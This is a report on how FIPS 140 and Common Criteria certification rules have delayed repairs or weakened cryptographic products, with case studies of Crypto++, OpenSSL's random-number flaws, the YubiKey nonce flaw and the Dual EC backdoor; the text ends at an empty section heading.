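# How Safety Certification Requirements Can Lock In Less Secure AI Practices

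## How product certification works and how it can hold security back

Product certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. Governments, banks and hospitals rely on certificates when they buy equipment whose safety or security they cannot easily check themselves. Certification is meant to make products safer, but in some documented cases a scheme's rules have made the certified version of a product less secure than the ordinary one, delayed repairs, or kept an outdated method in use.

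Economists explain the demand for certificates by describing a lemons market, in which bad products drive out good ones because customers cannot measure quality. Anderson (2020) writes in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of a standard textbook on security engineering, that security has been such a market for generations. An 1853 book on locksmithing defended publishing the trade's secrets because burglars already knew them and only the locksmiths' customers did not. Few people today can judge an antivirus program or a phone app, and in Anderson's experience most banks cannot judge professional security products either. If buyers go by brand name alone, a seller may do better to spend money on advertising than on security engineers. Certification lets these buyers check whether a product is on a list, even if they cannot judge its security.

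Insurers were among the first to organise such testing. Alarmed at the fire risk from electric light bulbs, the US insurance industry set up a joint laboratory in 1894 that became Underwriters' Laboratories. Insurers paid for much of the damage when a product failed, so they had some reason to want honest tests.

### One product's path to a certificate

Encryption software sold to the US government must meet FIPS 140, the federal security standard for cryptographic modules. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software, inside a defined boundary, that performs encryption and related functions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, writes the standard and runs the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. "Validation" is the US government's term for certification in this field.

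NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) sets out the steps for certifying a cryptographic module. FIPS 140-3 defines four security levels and eleven areas of requirements. For each requirement, a companion document lists the evidence the company must supply and what the tester must do with it. The company draws the boundary of its module, writes a public security policy for it, and takes both to an accredited laboratory of its choice, which acts as the evaluator. The laboratory reads the documentation and source code and runs the prescribed tests. It may not test a module that it helped to design or in which it holds a stake, but it may work with the company on any discrepancies before it reports.

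The report then goes to the CMVP, the certifying body, whose reviewers send questions back to the laboratory. Once satisfied, they issue a certificate and add the module to a public list. A federal agency can then look up the module and check that the version on offer is the one on the certificate. A changed product needs further review, called revalidation, before it counts as certified again. The version check matters because any change the company makes outside a validation or revalidation invalidates the module.

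NIST and its Canadian partner announced the programme in July 1995 to reduce duplicated work. Until then, each government office assessed encryption products by its own criteria, and vendors had to support every office separately. Federal agencies must now treat data protected by unvalidated cryptography as if it were plain text. But validation guarantees less than buyers may assume. NIST warns that a product containing a validated module is not itself validated, and that nobody has checked whether the product uses the module correctly.

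FIPS 140 has had three versions. The current one, FIPS 140-3, took effect in September 2019, and the CMVP began accepting submissions under it a year later, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*. Certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, were due to expire on 22 September 2026 (Lawlor, 2025).

Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, follows the same chain but covers far more kinds of product, from smartcards to printers. Because no single list of requirements would suit them all, the maker writes a "security target", a document that states which security functions the product has and how thoroughly the laboratory should examine them, often starting from a "protection profile", a template for a whole class of products. The laboratory tests the product against the security target, and a national body issues the certificate. Thoroughness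 runs from evaluation assurance level 1, which calls for functional testing, to level 7, which calls for a formally verified design. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, counted 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, and reported that obtaining one takes months or years of work and hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Members of the scheme, of which there were 36 countries in August 2025 according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, recognise each other's certificates. Because the maker writes the security target, two products certified at the same level can have been tested for quite different things. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells buyers on its *Common Criteria* page not to use an evaluation as the only measure of risk.

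### Certificates, licences and voluntary evaluation

A licence is permission that a maker must have to sell, release or use a product. In Europe, a car maker needs approval before a model goes on sale, usually after an independent laboratory has tested it. A toy maker vouches for its own product, without backing from an outside body, by putting a "CE" mark on it. Anderson calls this self-certification.

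In a voluntary evaluation, the maker submits to a test that no rule requires, and a poor result does not by itself keep the product off the market. The US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for this kind of evaluation, at least in form. AEI's *Can cybersecurity policy keep up with AI* describes a voluntary 30-day testing period under the order for highly capable AI models.

FIPS 140 validation falls between these. It is not a licence, since anyone may sell unvalidated encryption to a private company. But a firm that depends on federal contracts loses its market if it loses its certificate, so for that firm validation is in effect a licence. RAND, drawing on compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, counts enforcement among the four elements that such regimes need in order to work. Enforcement also makes a bad requirement hard to escape, because a maker can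 ignore a voluntary evaluator's bad recommendation but not a requirement it must meet to sell to its customers.

### Sixty years of evaluating computer security

Computers needed little protection from their own users until the 1960s, because they stood in locked rooms that few people could enter. Time-sharing changed this by letting several people use one machine at once, and defence and intelligence agencies began to ask how to keep classified data from ordinary users. Many experts thought the answer was to set standards and test systems against them. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Baker writes that this is still the closest anyone has come to an answer, but calls it "at best a partial success".

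A Pentagon task force under Willis Ware made the first serious attempt at an answer in a 1970 report. The task force concluded that the technology of the day could not protect classified information on a system open to users without clearance. It also proposed three kinds of certification: one for a product's design, one for each installation, including its procedures and people, and a periodic recertification. In *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012), Murdoch, Bond and Anderson trace both FIPS 140 and Common Criteria to this report and point out that the later schemes certify only designs. A design certificate cannot show that a bank or a ministry has set the product up safely.

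The task force's ideas reached the market through the Orange Book, a set of criteria that the US Defense Department published in 1983 and that evaluators at the National Security Agency (NSA) applied to commercial operating systems. Its classes ran from D, the lowest, to A1. From class B1 upwards, a system had to enforce military-style labels, so that a program handling secret data could not write it anywhere a person with a lower clearance might read it. Lipner (2015), who reviewed the criteria before publication, recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that their developers expected vendors to start at class C2, which did not require the labels, and climb quickly. But by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had completed an evaluation at B2 or above. He adds that commercial customers had no use for the labels, and that in a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with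 military email, a system built on the underlying model was almost unusable.

Evaluators also burdened vendors by asking for design documents that the Orange Book barely mentioned at the lower classes. Vendors hired people to write these documents for the evaluators rather than for their own programmers. An evaluation could take two or three years, and Anderson writes that the product was always obsolete by then.

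European governments built a rival scheme, ITSEC, in which the vendor rather than the government arranged the evaluation. FIPS 140 and Common Criteria kept that arrangement, and Common Criteria replaced both ITSEC and the Orange Book around the turn of the century. Delays continued under Common Criteria. Kash (2007) wrote in *Faulty criteria*, an editorial for a federal trade magazine, that government buyers had to choose between a certified product that was practically obsolete or needed an update and a current one that no laboratory had tested. By then independent researchers were looking for flaws in commercial products, and Lipner reports that evaluated products fared no better under attack than the rest. In 2014 the American arm of Common Criteria stopped broadly evaluating operating systems because it had concluded that the security benefit did not justify the cost.

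Lipner credits the Orange Book with making vendors take security more seriously, but thinks its negatives outweigh its positives. Baker reaches a similar verdict in a case study that Microsoft commissioned for its work on AI testing, and expects the politics behind these failures to affect whether AI safety and security standards succeed. The commissioned studies covered eight fields, from aviation to pharmaceuticals. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports that the experts agreed early design choices are hard to undo, because they carry what Baker called the "DNA" of their historical moment. Microsoft has a stake in the matter, since it would be subject to AI testing rules, but the Orange Book supports the point because it based a scheme for commercial software on the Pentagon's way of classifying paper documents. Outside the industry, Bryan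 Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, argued on a Lawfare podcast that NIST's record in setting IT standards gives reason to doubt that it can meet the cybersecurity demands now placed on it.

### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in occurs when a worse practice persists because changing it would mean losing the certificate or needing a new one. Much of this history is about expense and delay, which are real problems but do not by themselves amount to lock-in.

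Lock-in can be distinguished from ordinary cost or delay with a simple inequality. Let *b* be the maker's gain from an improvement, *c* its engineering cost, and *r* the extra burden of certification, which includes laboratory fees, staff time and the sales lost while the new version has no certificate. Without certification, the maker goes ahead whenever *b* is greater than *c*. With certification, *b* has to exceed *c* + *r*. If it does, the improvement still arrives, but later or at a higher price, which is ordinary cost or delay. If *b* is smaller than *c*, the maker would not have made the improvement even without certification. Lock-in occurs when *c* < *b* < *c* + *r*, because the maker would make the improvement without certification but not with it.

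A standard can become outdated without locking in less secure practices. Anderson notes that a laboratory in 2000 might have required a high-security lock to resist picking for ten minutes while ignoring "bumping", a way of opening locks that had become a major threat by 2010. By then the certificate was a poor guide for buyers, but the standard set only a minimum, so locksmiths could still add protection against bumping.

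Certification can hold security back through five mechanisms:

- A required feature does harm. The maker has to add something, or leave something out, that makes the product weaker, and cannot put it right without failing the standard. The cryptographic library Crypto++ is one reported case.
- The certificate covers only one version. A maker that repairs a flaw then has a better product without a certificate. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) acknowledges this, and strongly recommends patching all the same.
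- A rule fixes the method. Its authors wrote down the best technique they knew instead of the result they wanted, and users must keep to the technique after a better one appears.
- The cost of approval falls only on new designs. Small changes to an approved product go through cheaply while a fresh design pays in full, so makers stretch the old one.
- The evaluator has the wrong incentives. A laboratory that depends on the maker for its fees may be slow to find fault, and a buyer who wants the certificate mainly as a shield against liability may not mind. Weak products then keep their certificates, and better ones gain little by comparison.

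### How to tell whether certification is the cause

Showing that certification made a product worse requires comparing the certified product with what the same maker would have shipped without the requirement. A comparison with an ideal product doesn't show the effect of certification, and a comparison with a competitor's product also reflects every other difference between the two firms. The best evidence comes from a maker that ships certified and uncertified builds of the same software, because the differences can be inspected directly. A change made just before an evaluation, or undone soon after the requirement lapsed, is nearly as good. A developer's complaint is weaker evidence on its own, since certification is expensive and tedious and developers have reason to dislike it regardless of its effect on security.

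By this test, a flaw in a certified product is not by itself evidence against certification. The IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant device that banks used to guard encryption keys, shows why. It was certified at FIPS 140's highest level and had layers of tamper-detecting mesh and X-ray detectors, but Murdoch and colleagues explain how attackers could still extract its keys without touching the hardware. The device would release a strong 112-bit key only if it was encrypted under another 112-bit key. But it would also generate weak 56-bit keys, which an attacker in 2001 could find by brute force in two days. The device didn't bind the two halves of a 112-bit key together, so an attacker could join two of these known 56-bit keys into a 112-bit key, have the device export all its other keys encrypted under that one, and decrypt them.

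The hole was in IBM's key-management software, which the evaluation had not covered, and the certificate may well have given banks false comfort. But there is no sign that FIPS 140 led IBM to write the software that way, and IBM would most likely have shipped the same code without the certificate. The same is true of the serious vulnerabilities that Janovsky and colleagues list in products certified at high assurance levels.

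One apparent success of certification is that the access controls required by the Orange Book's class C2 are now common. Most major vendors put their operating systems through evaluation at that class, but Lipner considers it an open question whether they would have added the controls anyway.

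## Three cryptographic products weakened by certification requirements

Crypto++ is a free, open-source library of encryption routines that the programmer Wei Dai wrote for others to build into their products. On 5 September 2003 the CMVP added it to the list of validated modules at level 1, the lowest level of FIPS 140-2. Dai's employer, Groove Networks, had paid for the validation. Dai described the process that day in a post to a cryptography mailing list, *OpenSSL *source* to get FIPS 140-2 Level 1 certification* (Dai, 2003). According to the post, NIST insisted that it could validate only compiled code. It verbally agreed to accept Crypto++ as a static library, one compiled form, but refused it during the final review, so Dai had to convert it to another form, a DLL, at the last moment.

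### What the rule did to Crypto++

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into machine code, which is very hard to read. A static library is a collection of compiled pieces. When a programmer builds an application, a tool called a linker copies in the pieces that the application uses and leaves out the rest. A DLL, or dynamic link library, is a separate file that the application loads when it runs, and it contains everything its maker put in it.

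Dai's complaint in 2003 was about the choice of algorithms. Crypto++ offered many, and with a static library each application would include only the ones it needed, but a DLL has to contain a selection made in advance. Dai put only the NIST-approved algorithms in the DLL and supplied the others in a second, static library for use alongside it. The project's own guide, Crypto++ Wiki's *FIPS DLL*, calls this arrangement "a pain point to say the least" and advises programmers to avoid the DLL if they can. The arrangement is awkward, but it is not obviously less secure.

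The security complaint dates from 2024, when the US government announced the leadership of its AI Safety Institute, a new NIST body for testing advanced AI models. In an online discussion of the news, the developer of an open-source cryptographic library, whose account matches Dai's, cited a NIST requirement as an example of how such an agency can go wrong. Anyone claiming compliance had to run a file that the developer had compiled, and so had to trust that the developer hadn't hidden a backdoor in it. NIST would not grant an exception. The developer had also told the story to Paul Christiano, the institute's new head of AI safety.

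Users who compile a library from source know that the program came from code they can read, or that others have read, while users who download the vendor's compiled file have to trust the vendor about this. A dishonest vendor could compile a slightly altered version, such as one whose random numbers the vendor can predict, and the published source would not reveal the change. An honest vendor could do the same unknowingly if someone had broken into the machine that compiles the code.

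The Crypto++ DLL checks itself when it loads by computing a message authentication code over its own contents and comparing the result with a stored value. The key is fixed and published in the source code, so the check catches only accidental damage. It doesn't protect against a backdoor added by the vendor, because the vendor computes the stored value after the backdoor is in place.

The security policy for a later version, *Security Policy Crypto++ Library Versions 5.3.0 [32-bit and 64-bit]* (Dai, 2007), states that the validation covers only the DLL that the vendor compiled and provided, not the source code or the static library. A federal contractor that compiled the same source on its own machine therefore had an unvalidated module.

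The source was never secret, though, and NIST noted in its entry for the first validation that it was available on request. A suspicious user could have tried to rebuild the DLL on an identical set-up and compare the two files. The developer acknowledged this in 2024, but recalled that the linker may have randomised some addresses, which would have made the files differ. The developer had never documented a procedure for rebuilding the file, and nobody had asked for one. A reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file every time, would have let users check the DLL without an exception from NIST.

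The rule therefore removed a useful check, at least for users who needed the certificate, but nobody has reported a backdoor in the DLL or any harm from the requirement. Buyers of closed commercial software run the vendor's compiled code on trust anyway. The 2003 post, written when the dispute was fresh, doesn't mention backdoors, so the argument about trust, though sound, may not have been what the two sides were arguing about at the time.

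Crypto++ went through validation twice more. NIST's *Certificate #562* (2005) covers version 5.2.3, and the 2007 validation covered version 5.3.0, which added defences for the AES cipher against timing attacks, which recover a key by measuring how long encryption takes. Dai drafted the security policy for that version in October 2006 and was still revising it in response to CMVP comments the following July. After that the project decided validation was too expensive to repeat, and deprecated the DLL in 2018. The 2007 build remained the newest validated version, although the ordinary library continued to version 8.0 and beyond.

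### How OpenSSL got its source code validated

In the 2003 post, Dai wrote that he would be "very surprised" if NIST ever validated the source code of OpenSSL, the open-source library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. NIST validated it less than three years later. The Open Source Software Institute (OSSI), a US non-profit, had applied for the validation with sponsorship from a Defense Department medical logistics programme and Hewlett-Packard.

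NIST had a technical reason for its reluctance. A certificate has to refer to a fixed object, but the same source code compiles to different machine code on different computers. Marquess (2008), in *OpenSSL FIPS 140-2 Security Policy*, explains that linkers can also rearrange compiled code or drop parts that an application does not use, and that a validated module must prevent both. This probably also explains the refusal of Dai's static library. Dai liked static libraries because the linker leaves out unused algorithms, but the code in the finished application then differs from the code the laboratory tested.

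OSSI's solution was to replace the single check on a finished file with a chain of checks:

1. The security policy contains a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the entire source distribution. Because the policy is posted on the CMVP's own website, nobody can quietly change the fingerprint. The user computes it afresh and compares.
2. The user compiles the source, with no optional settings, into one solid block of machine code. The build process computes a second fingerprint for this block.
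3. When a programmer links the block into an application, the build process checks the second fingerprint.
4. The finished application checks the block again when it runs.

Users who follow the steps without changing anything compile the encryption code themselves, from source that anyone can inspect, so they no longer need to trust a vendor's binary. This resolves the 2024 complaint but not the 2003 one, because every application includes the whole block, even the algorithms it never uses.

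The CMVP first validated the OpenSSL module in January 2006 but withdrew the validation four days later, according to Computerwoche's *OpenSSL security validation encryption tool uncertain*. It validated a revised module in March and suspended that certificate in June. When the CMVP's website listed the certificate as revoked on 14 July, OSSI's director, John Weathersby, complained in Route Fifty's *Open Source encryption module loses FIPS certification* (2006) of losing it for unexplained reasons "after three-and-a-half years of work". Route Fifty's *Status of OpenSSL FIPS certification shifts again* (2006) reports that the listing changed back to a suspension within days. Agencies that already had the module could keep using it, but no others could buy it. The CMVP validated a successor, version 1.1.1, in February 2007.

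In Hoover's *OpenSSL may see revalidation soon*, Weathersby blames the June suspension on extensive complaints from anonymous vendors, who had an obvious motive because a free validated module would undercut their own products. But the complaints also identified a real flaw. Code inside the module's boundary called code outside it, which the validation did not cover. *FIPS 140-2 Validation Revoked* (Leitl, 2006) reproduces an exchange in which the programmer Richard Salz describes a sample program that exploited this flaw to print private keys on the screen and make the random number generator return the same value every time. Steve Marquess, who managed the validation for OSSI, replied that level 1 does not require protection against an attacker who can already tamper with the software. But he admitted that the team had been less careful about some of these calls than it should have been,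 and the team moved that code inside the boundary. Marquess also reported that the CMVP regarded the July revocation as a clerical error.

OpenSSL's success shows that FIPS 140-2 did not rule out source-based validation. NIST refused Dai and accepted OSSI under the same standard, so the obstacle was the certifying body's interpretation. An agency that wanted Crypto++ could not waive the requirement either. A 2002 law had ended agencies' power to waive mandatory federal standards, as NIST announced in August 2003 in a notice preserved on the same page as its *Non-Compliance update to Certificate #733* (2007). An applicant with an unusual but possibly safer product therefore had to persuade the CMVP.

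That took two large sponsors, a new technical design and, in Marquess's estimate, about four years. Even well-established projects wait years for validation, so the exception doesn't account for all of that time. OpenSSL's more recent module, version 3.1.2, entered validation in 2022 and received its certificate in March 2025 (OpenSSL, 2025). In a 2006 Computerworld article that Teitelbaum circulated to fellow developers, Marquess also attributed the earlier delay to requirements written for hardware and to the CMVP's repeated changes in how it applied them to software.

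The exception lasted, and later OpenSSL modules were also validated as source code, including the one in NIST's *Certificate #1747*. It did not help Crypto++, whose 2007 validation still covered only a DLL, although OSSI had by then shown that source code could be validated. It is unclear whether Dai asked again, and a small project might reasonably have decided that copying OSSI's design was not worth the effort. The episode also shows why a certifying body might hesitate to grant exceptions. OSSI's design was new to everyone involved, and both the laboratory and the CMVP missed the boundary flaw until outsiders pointed it out.

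### The 2007 OpenSSL flaw

FIPS 140-2 also required modules to test themselves, and in two products these tests led to predictable random numbers. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, but a computer program always gives the same output from the same input. Software therefore uses a pseudorandom number generator, which stretches a short secret value, the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who knows the seed can run the same program to reproduce the numbers and any keys made from them. The generator must therefore be seeded with a fresh value that an attacker can't guess, for example one derived from the irregular timing of hardware events.

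The validated OpenSSL module used a standard design called ANSI X9.31. Each block of output *R* comes from

*R* = E<sub>K</sub>(E<sub>K</sub>(*T*) ⊕ *V*)

where E<sub>K</sub> is encryption under a key *K*, *T* is the date and time, *V* is the seed, which changes after every block, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. The security depends on keeping *K* and *V* secret, because an attacker can often guess the time.

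In a known-answer test, a module loads such a generator with a fixed key, seed and time and checks that the output matches a precomputed answer. The generator must then be reseeded with secret values. In version 1.1.1 of the OpenSSL module, a coding error in the self-test prevented this automatic reseeding, as OpenSSL (2007) explained in its security advisory. The generator kept using the key and seed from the last self-test, and only the date and time changed.

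Suppose an attacker knows to within a second when a key was made, and the clock counts in microseconds. The attacker then has a million values of *T* to try, or about 2<sup>20</sup>, which an ordinary computer can work through in moments. A properly made 128-bit key would have 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities. Later calls to the generator are harder to reproduce because each adds another unknown time, which is why OpenSSL warned particularly about the first few calls.

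The flaw affected only the validated module, and only in applications that had switched on its FIPS mode. The ordinary OpenSSL library was unaffected. Engineers at the software company Red Hat learned of the problem privately on 19 November 2007, and one of them commented in Hoger's *CVE-2007-5502 openssl FIPS module PRNG flaw* (2007) that Red Hat was safe because it did not ship the certified version. The difference between the two versions is close to ideal evidence for tracing the cause, since the same developers maintained both.

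The developers had two working patches by the time they published the flaw on 29 November, but they could not put either into the validated module without approval, and they advised users to wait. Federal users could therefore either run the flawed version or patch it and go out of compliance, according to Route Fifty's *Flaws found in OpenSSL encryption module*. On 30 November, NIST declared the generator non-compliant and told users not to rely on it for random numbers. Because almost all cryptographic software needs random numbers, the flawed version was now out of compliance for most purposes too. NIST's decision was right for security, but it left federal users of the module with no compliant version.

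Approval was slow partly because the CMVP wanted a second, harmless bug in another required self-test corrected at the same time. FIPS 140-2 also draws a boundary around each algorithm within a module, and changes inside that boundary take much longer to approve. In an update forwarded in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module* (Metzger, 2007), Marquess explained that the team could work around the dangerous bug from outside the boundary, but not the harmless one.

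Marquess hoped that approval might take as little as a couple of weeks. On 3 January 2008, the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, still had no better solution than waiting for an approved version (Dormann, 2008, *OpenSSL FIPS Object Module fails to properly generate random seeds*). The CMVP validated the repaired version, 1.1.2, on 29 February, according to a copy of its records kept by Cryptsoft. The revision history in Marquess's security policy for that version mentions the patch as early as 14 November 2007, so federal users waited about three and a half months for a repair that already existed.

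### The 2019 YubiKey flaw

A YubiKey is a small plug-in device that holds secret keys for logging in to computer systems or signing documents. Its maker, Yubico, sells a separate FIPS Series to customers who need validated products. In March 2019 the company found that FIPS Series firmware versions 4.4.2 and 4.4.4 produced partly predictable values just after the device was plugged in. Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019) traces the problem to a buffer, a small area of memory for storing random values. The FIPS self-tests run at startup left some predictable data in the buffer, and the first operations afterwards used that data as if it were random. The device worked normally once those operations had used up the predictable data.

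The consequences depended on what the device did first. A new RSA key of at least 2,048 bits might contain up to 80 predictable bits, which Yubico did not consider enough to put the key in immediate danger. Signatures made with ECDSA, a widely used signing method, were much more exposed. Each ECDSA signature needs a fresh secret number called a nonce, *k*. The signer publishes two values, *r*, which is derived from the nonce, and *s*, where

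*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

Here *h* is a fingerprint of the message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns a single nonce can rearrange this equation to calculate the private key, *d* = (*sk* − *h*)/*r* mod *n*.

In the affected YubiKeys, up to 80 of the nonce's 256 bits were always the same. An attacker who knows these 80 bits gets roughly 80 bits of information about the 256-bit key from each signature, so four signatures contain enough to recover the key in principle. Mathematicians have standard methods for combining such partial leaks. Yubico warned that an attacker with several signatures might reconstruct the private key.

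To collect signatures from website logins, an attacker would have had to break into the user's computer or defeat the encryption of the connection, and would usually have needed the password as well to impersonate the user. Signed software and documents are easier to collect because people publish them. Yubico knew of no actual attacks.

None of Yubico's other products had the flaw. This evidence is slightly weaker than in the OpenSSL case because Yubico's product lines may differ in other ways, but the predictable data came directly from the FIPS tests. Yubico made corrected firmware available on 30 April and offered to replace the affected devices. When it published its advisory on 13 June, the old versions had lost their certification and the new firmware was still being recertified.

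### Whether the self-test requirement was to blame

A defender of FIPS 140-2 can reply that both failures were programming mistakes. The standard required makers to test their generators, but not to leave test data behind or skip the seeding. Other modules met the same requirement safely. OpenSSL's own version 1.2, already in validation in 2007, did not have the seeding flaw. Each maker could probably have avoided the problem by testing a separate copy of the generator and then erasing it. A known-answer self-test can also catch an encryption routine that a faulty compiler or damaged memory has broken, and that might otherwise go on producing weak or useless output. Two bad outcomes do not show that the tests do more harm than good.

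This reply shows that the standard did not demand weak products, but not that the requirement was harmless. Without the mandatory tests, the YubiKey's buffer would not have contained test data and OpenSSL's self-test would not have had a coding error. Both makers' ordinary products were unaffected. The tests were also badly suited to detecting the resulting problem. A known-answer test supplies its own seed, so a generator can pass it and then run without a secret one. The other required test, which OpenSSL also implemented incorrectly, checks that the generator does not repeat itself, and a generator with a publicly known seed will pass that too.

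Engineers discussing the OpenSSL flaw in 2007 thought such bugs were to be expected. In a message that Simon (2007) quotes and answers in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module*, Jerry Leichter argued that every new mode of operation brings a new way to fail. Random number generators are especially prone to this because testers want predictable output and users need unpredictable output. A generator that can be tested this way more or less needs two modes, and the product must switch reliably from one to the other, which both the OpenSSL module and the YubiKey failed to do.

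Simon had also met a case in which certification would have weakened a product even if nobody had made a mistake. Some years earlier, while one of Simon's products was going through level 2 certification, the scheme introduced a known-answer test for an older generator of the same general kind. The test assumed that the generator's internal counter went up by exactly one for every block. Simon's product used a clock or a free-running counter instead, which is harder for an attacker to predict, so it could not pass as it stood. Simon could have added a special mode for the test and kept the better design for normal operation, but the laboratory was sceptical of that. Simon would instead have used the more predictable counter all the time, so that the product ran the same code the laboratory had tested. The requirement came into force late enough for the product to ship unchanged. This is one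 engineer's recollection of an unnamed product, so it is weak evidence on its own.

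## Certificates that cover only one version of a product

If a validated module is changed, even by a one-line fix, its certificate no longer covers it. Federal users of OpenSSL faced this problem in 2007, and users of voting machines and medical devices have faced it too.

### Why a patch voids the validation

Suppose a firm sells a validated encryption library and a researcher finds a flaw in it. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), the repair goes through roughly these steps:

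1. The firm works out whether the flaw lies inside the module boundary. Code outside the boundary is not part of the module, so the firm can change it freely. A repair inside the boundary changes the module.
2. The firm gives the repaired module a new version number. The certificate names the vendor, the version and the operating environments in which the laboratory ran its tests, so it does not cover the new version.
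3. The firm hires an accredited laboratory, and together they decide which of twelve kinds of submission the change belongs to.
4. The laboratory examines each modification and runs the tests that the change affects. For a security repair it also runs a standard set of regression tests, which check that the repair has not broken anything else. If the repair touches an encryption algorithm, the algorithm may need its own tests again.
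5. The CMVP reviews the laboratory's report and then adds the new version to the existing certificate or issues a new one.

The wait depends largely on step 3. Changes that do not affect security, and changes that only correct a published vulnerability, go into separate queues that the CMVP expects to move faster. Most other security changes join the same first-come, first-served queue as new modules, provided they alter less than 30 per cent of the module's security features. NIST applies that limit to each category of feature separately, so changing two of ten approved security services counts as a 20 per cent change in that category. A firm that goes over the limit in any category has to start again with a full submission.

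A configuration can also fall outside the certificate without any change to the module's code, because the certificate lists the environments that the laboratory tested. Marquess (2015), in *End of the line for the OpenSSL FIPS Object Module?*, announced that OpenSSL could no longer add new platforms to certificate #1747. Marquess feared that this seemingly trivial obstacle would end open-source validation, because the plans for a successor were already barely affordable. OpenSSL did eventually get newer modules validated.

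Users who depend on validated cryptography "face a dilemma", according to NIST's page for a project meant to reduce the problem. They need frequent patches to stay ahead of attackers, but if they also want to stay validated, the "existing CMVP validation process does not permit rapid implementation of these updates".

NIST advises organisations to patch quickly and then seek an expedited revalidation, but says each must decide for itself because the CMVP has neither the information nor the authority to do so. Until the revalidation is complete, an agency that follows this advice is using unvalidated cryptography, which counts as no protection under the federal rule. Vaughan (2024), in *The Brown M&M's of NIST 800-53*, quotes NIST's statement of that rule, which also bars agencies from using a module whose validation the CMVP has revoked. An official who reads the rule literally could conclude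 that a validated module with a known flaw protects the data but the repaired module does not.

### The Dual EC bug that OpenSSL left alone

In 2013 the OpenSSL project learned of a serious bug in its validated module and decided not to fix it. The bug was in Dual EC DRBG (Dual EC), one of four random number generators in the NIST standard SP 800-90A. Cryptographers had long suspected that the NSA had built a backdoor into Dual EC. *A new Dual EC DRBG flaw* (Edge, 2014) describes it as about a thousand times slower than the other three and reports that NIST included it only at the NSA's behest.

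The suspicion concerns two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, and therefore multiplied by whole numbers. Write *x*(*A*) for the first coordinate of a point *A*. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the bits of *x*(*sQ*), and then replaces *s* with *x*(*sP*) for the next round. An outsider who sees the output cannot feasibly work back to *s*. But suppose that whoever chose the points kept a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can try all the possible values of the few missing bits, reconstruct the point *sQ*, and multiply it by *d*:

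*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The first coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next secret number, and anyone who knows it can predict everything that follows. According to Edge, an attacker would need 32 bytes of output. It was not publicly known whether anyone had kept such a number.

In December 2013 Steve Marquess of OpenSSL announced that Stephen Checkoway and Matt Green of Johns Hopkins University had found a bug that prevented all use of Dual EC in version 2.0 of the validated module. The bug was in the required check that the generator does not repeat itself. On the first call there is no earlier block of output to compare, so the module generates one, stores it for comparison and discards it. OpenSSL's code did this without advancing the generator to its next state, so in normal use the module reported that the generator was stuck. Adding one line of code would have fixed the bug.

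The validation tests had missed the bug. According to Marquess, the module had passed the algorithm tests several hundred times on various platforms. The tests need the first block of output, which the generator normally discards, so they ran in a special mode that keeps it, and the generator worked in that mode. Marquess thought there might be a better way to write the repetition check. But the project had lost a validation over an earlier version of the check, and the team preferred a design that the CMVP had already accepted.

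OpenSSL published the one-line patch but called it "of academic interest only", because any change to the source code would leave users with an unvalidated module. NIST had by then withdrawn its support for the Dual EC generator, and the project decided to remove it. Edge points out that removing it would require about as much retesting as fixing it.

The case is a weaker example of certification preventing a repair than it sounds. The bug proved that nobody was using Dual EC in OpenSSL, so a repair had no value, and a working version would have been more dangerous than a broken one. The removal is better evidence, because the project had to go through formal retesting to delete code that it distrusted and that nobody used. A one-line repair to a generator that people relied on would have required the same process.

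### Whether FIPS 140-2 required Dual EC

FIPS 140-2 did not require every validated library to include Dual EC, although Edge's article repeats this common claim. DavidJohnston (2014) pointed out in a reader comment on the article that a module's generator had to comply with SP 800-90A, and that any one of the four generators in that standard was enough. Marquess had called SP 800-90A "more or less mandatory", which may have led people to think that modules had to implement all of it.

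OpenSSL included Dual EC, which no rule required, because a sponsor had asked for everything in SP 800-90A. The project already knew of the generator's dubious reputation and left it off by default. OpenSSL says it agreed to the request because a validation took a year on average and the project had to wait years between them, so it tried to pack as much as possible into each one.

FIPS 140-2 restricted how a vendor could implement Dual EC. SP 800-90A let implementers generate their own points, which would have removed the suspicion that somebody else knew *d*. OpenSSL asked its laboratory whether it could do this, and the laboratory replied that a FIPS 140-2 module had to use the published points. A vendor could leave Dual EC out, but could not include a safer form of it and keep the certificate.

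### A quicker route for published vulnerabilities

The CMVP has since made some repairs easier to approve. Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018) describes how a group that included Thales, a maker of encryption hardware, worked for two years on a quicker procedure, which NIST adopted in May 2018. It applies to flaws in the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard public catalogue of software flaws. Under FIPS 140-2 the CMVP also waived its fee for these submissions to encourage vendors to patch, according to atsec's *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*. (atsec is a testing laboratory.)

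FIPS 140-3 has kept this route. The vendor does not have to meet most guidance published since its original submission, so a small repair does not turn into a general overhaul. But the laboratory must confirm that the vendor has made no security changes except those needed to correct the flaw. A vendor whose ordinary product has changed since validation probably faces extra work, because it has to add the repair to the older, validated version.

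Once the CMVP approves the repaired version, it normally removes the old one from the certificate, which effectively revokes the old version's validation. NIST allows exceptions if users can avoid the flaw by following instructions in the module's security policy. To stay validated, a user therefore has to run the flawed version until the repaired one is approved, and then usually has to stop using it.

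### How long modules wait

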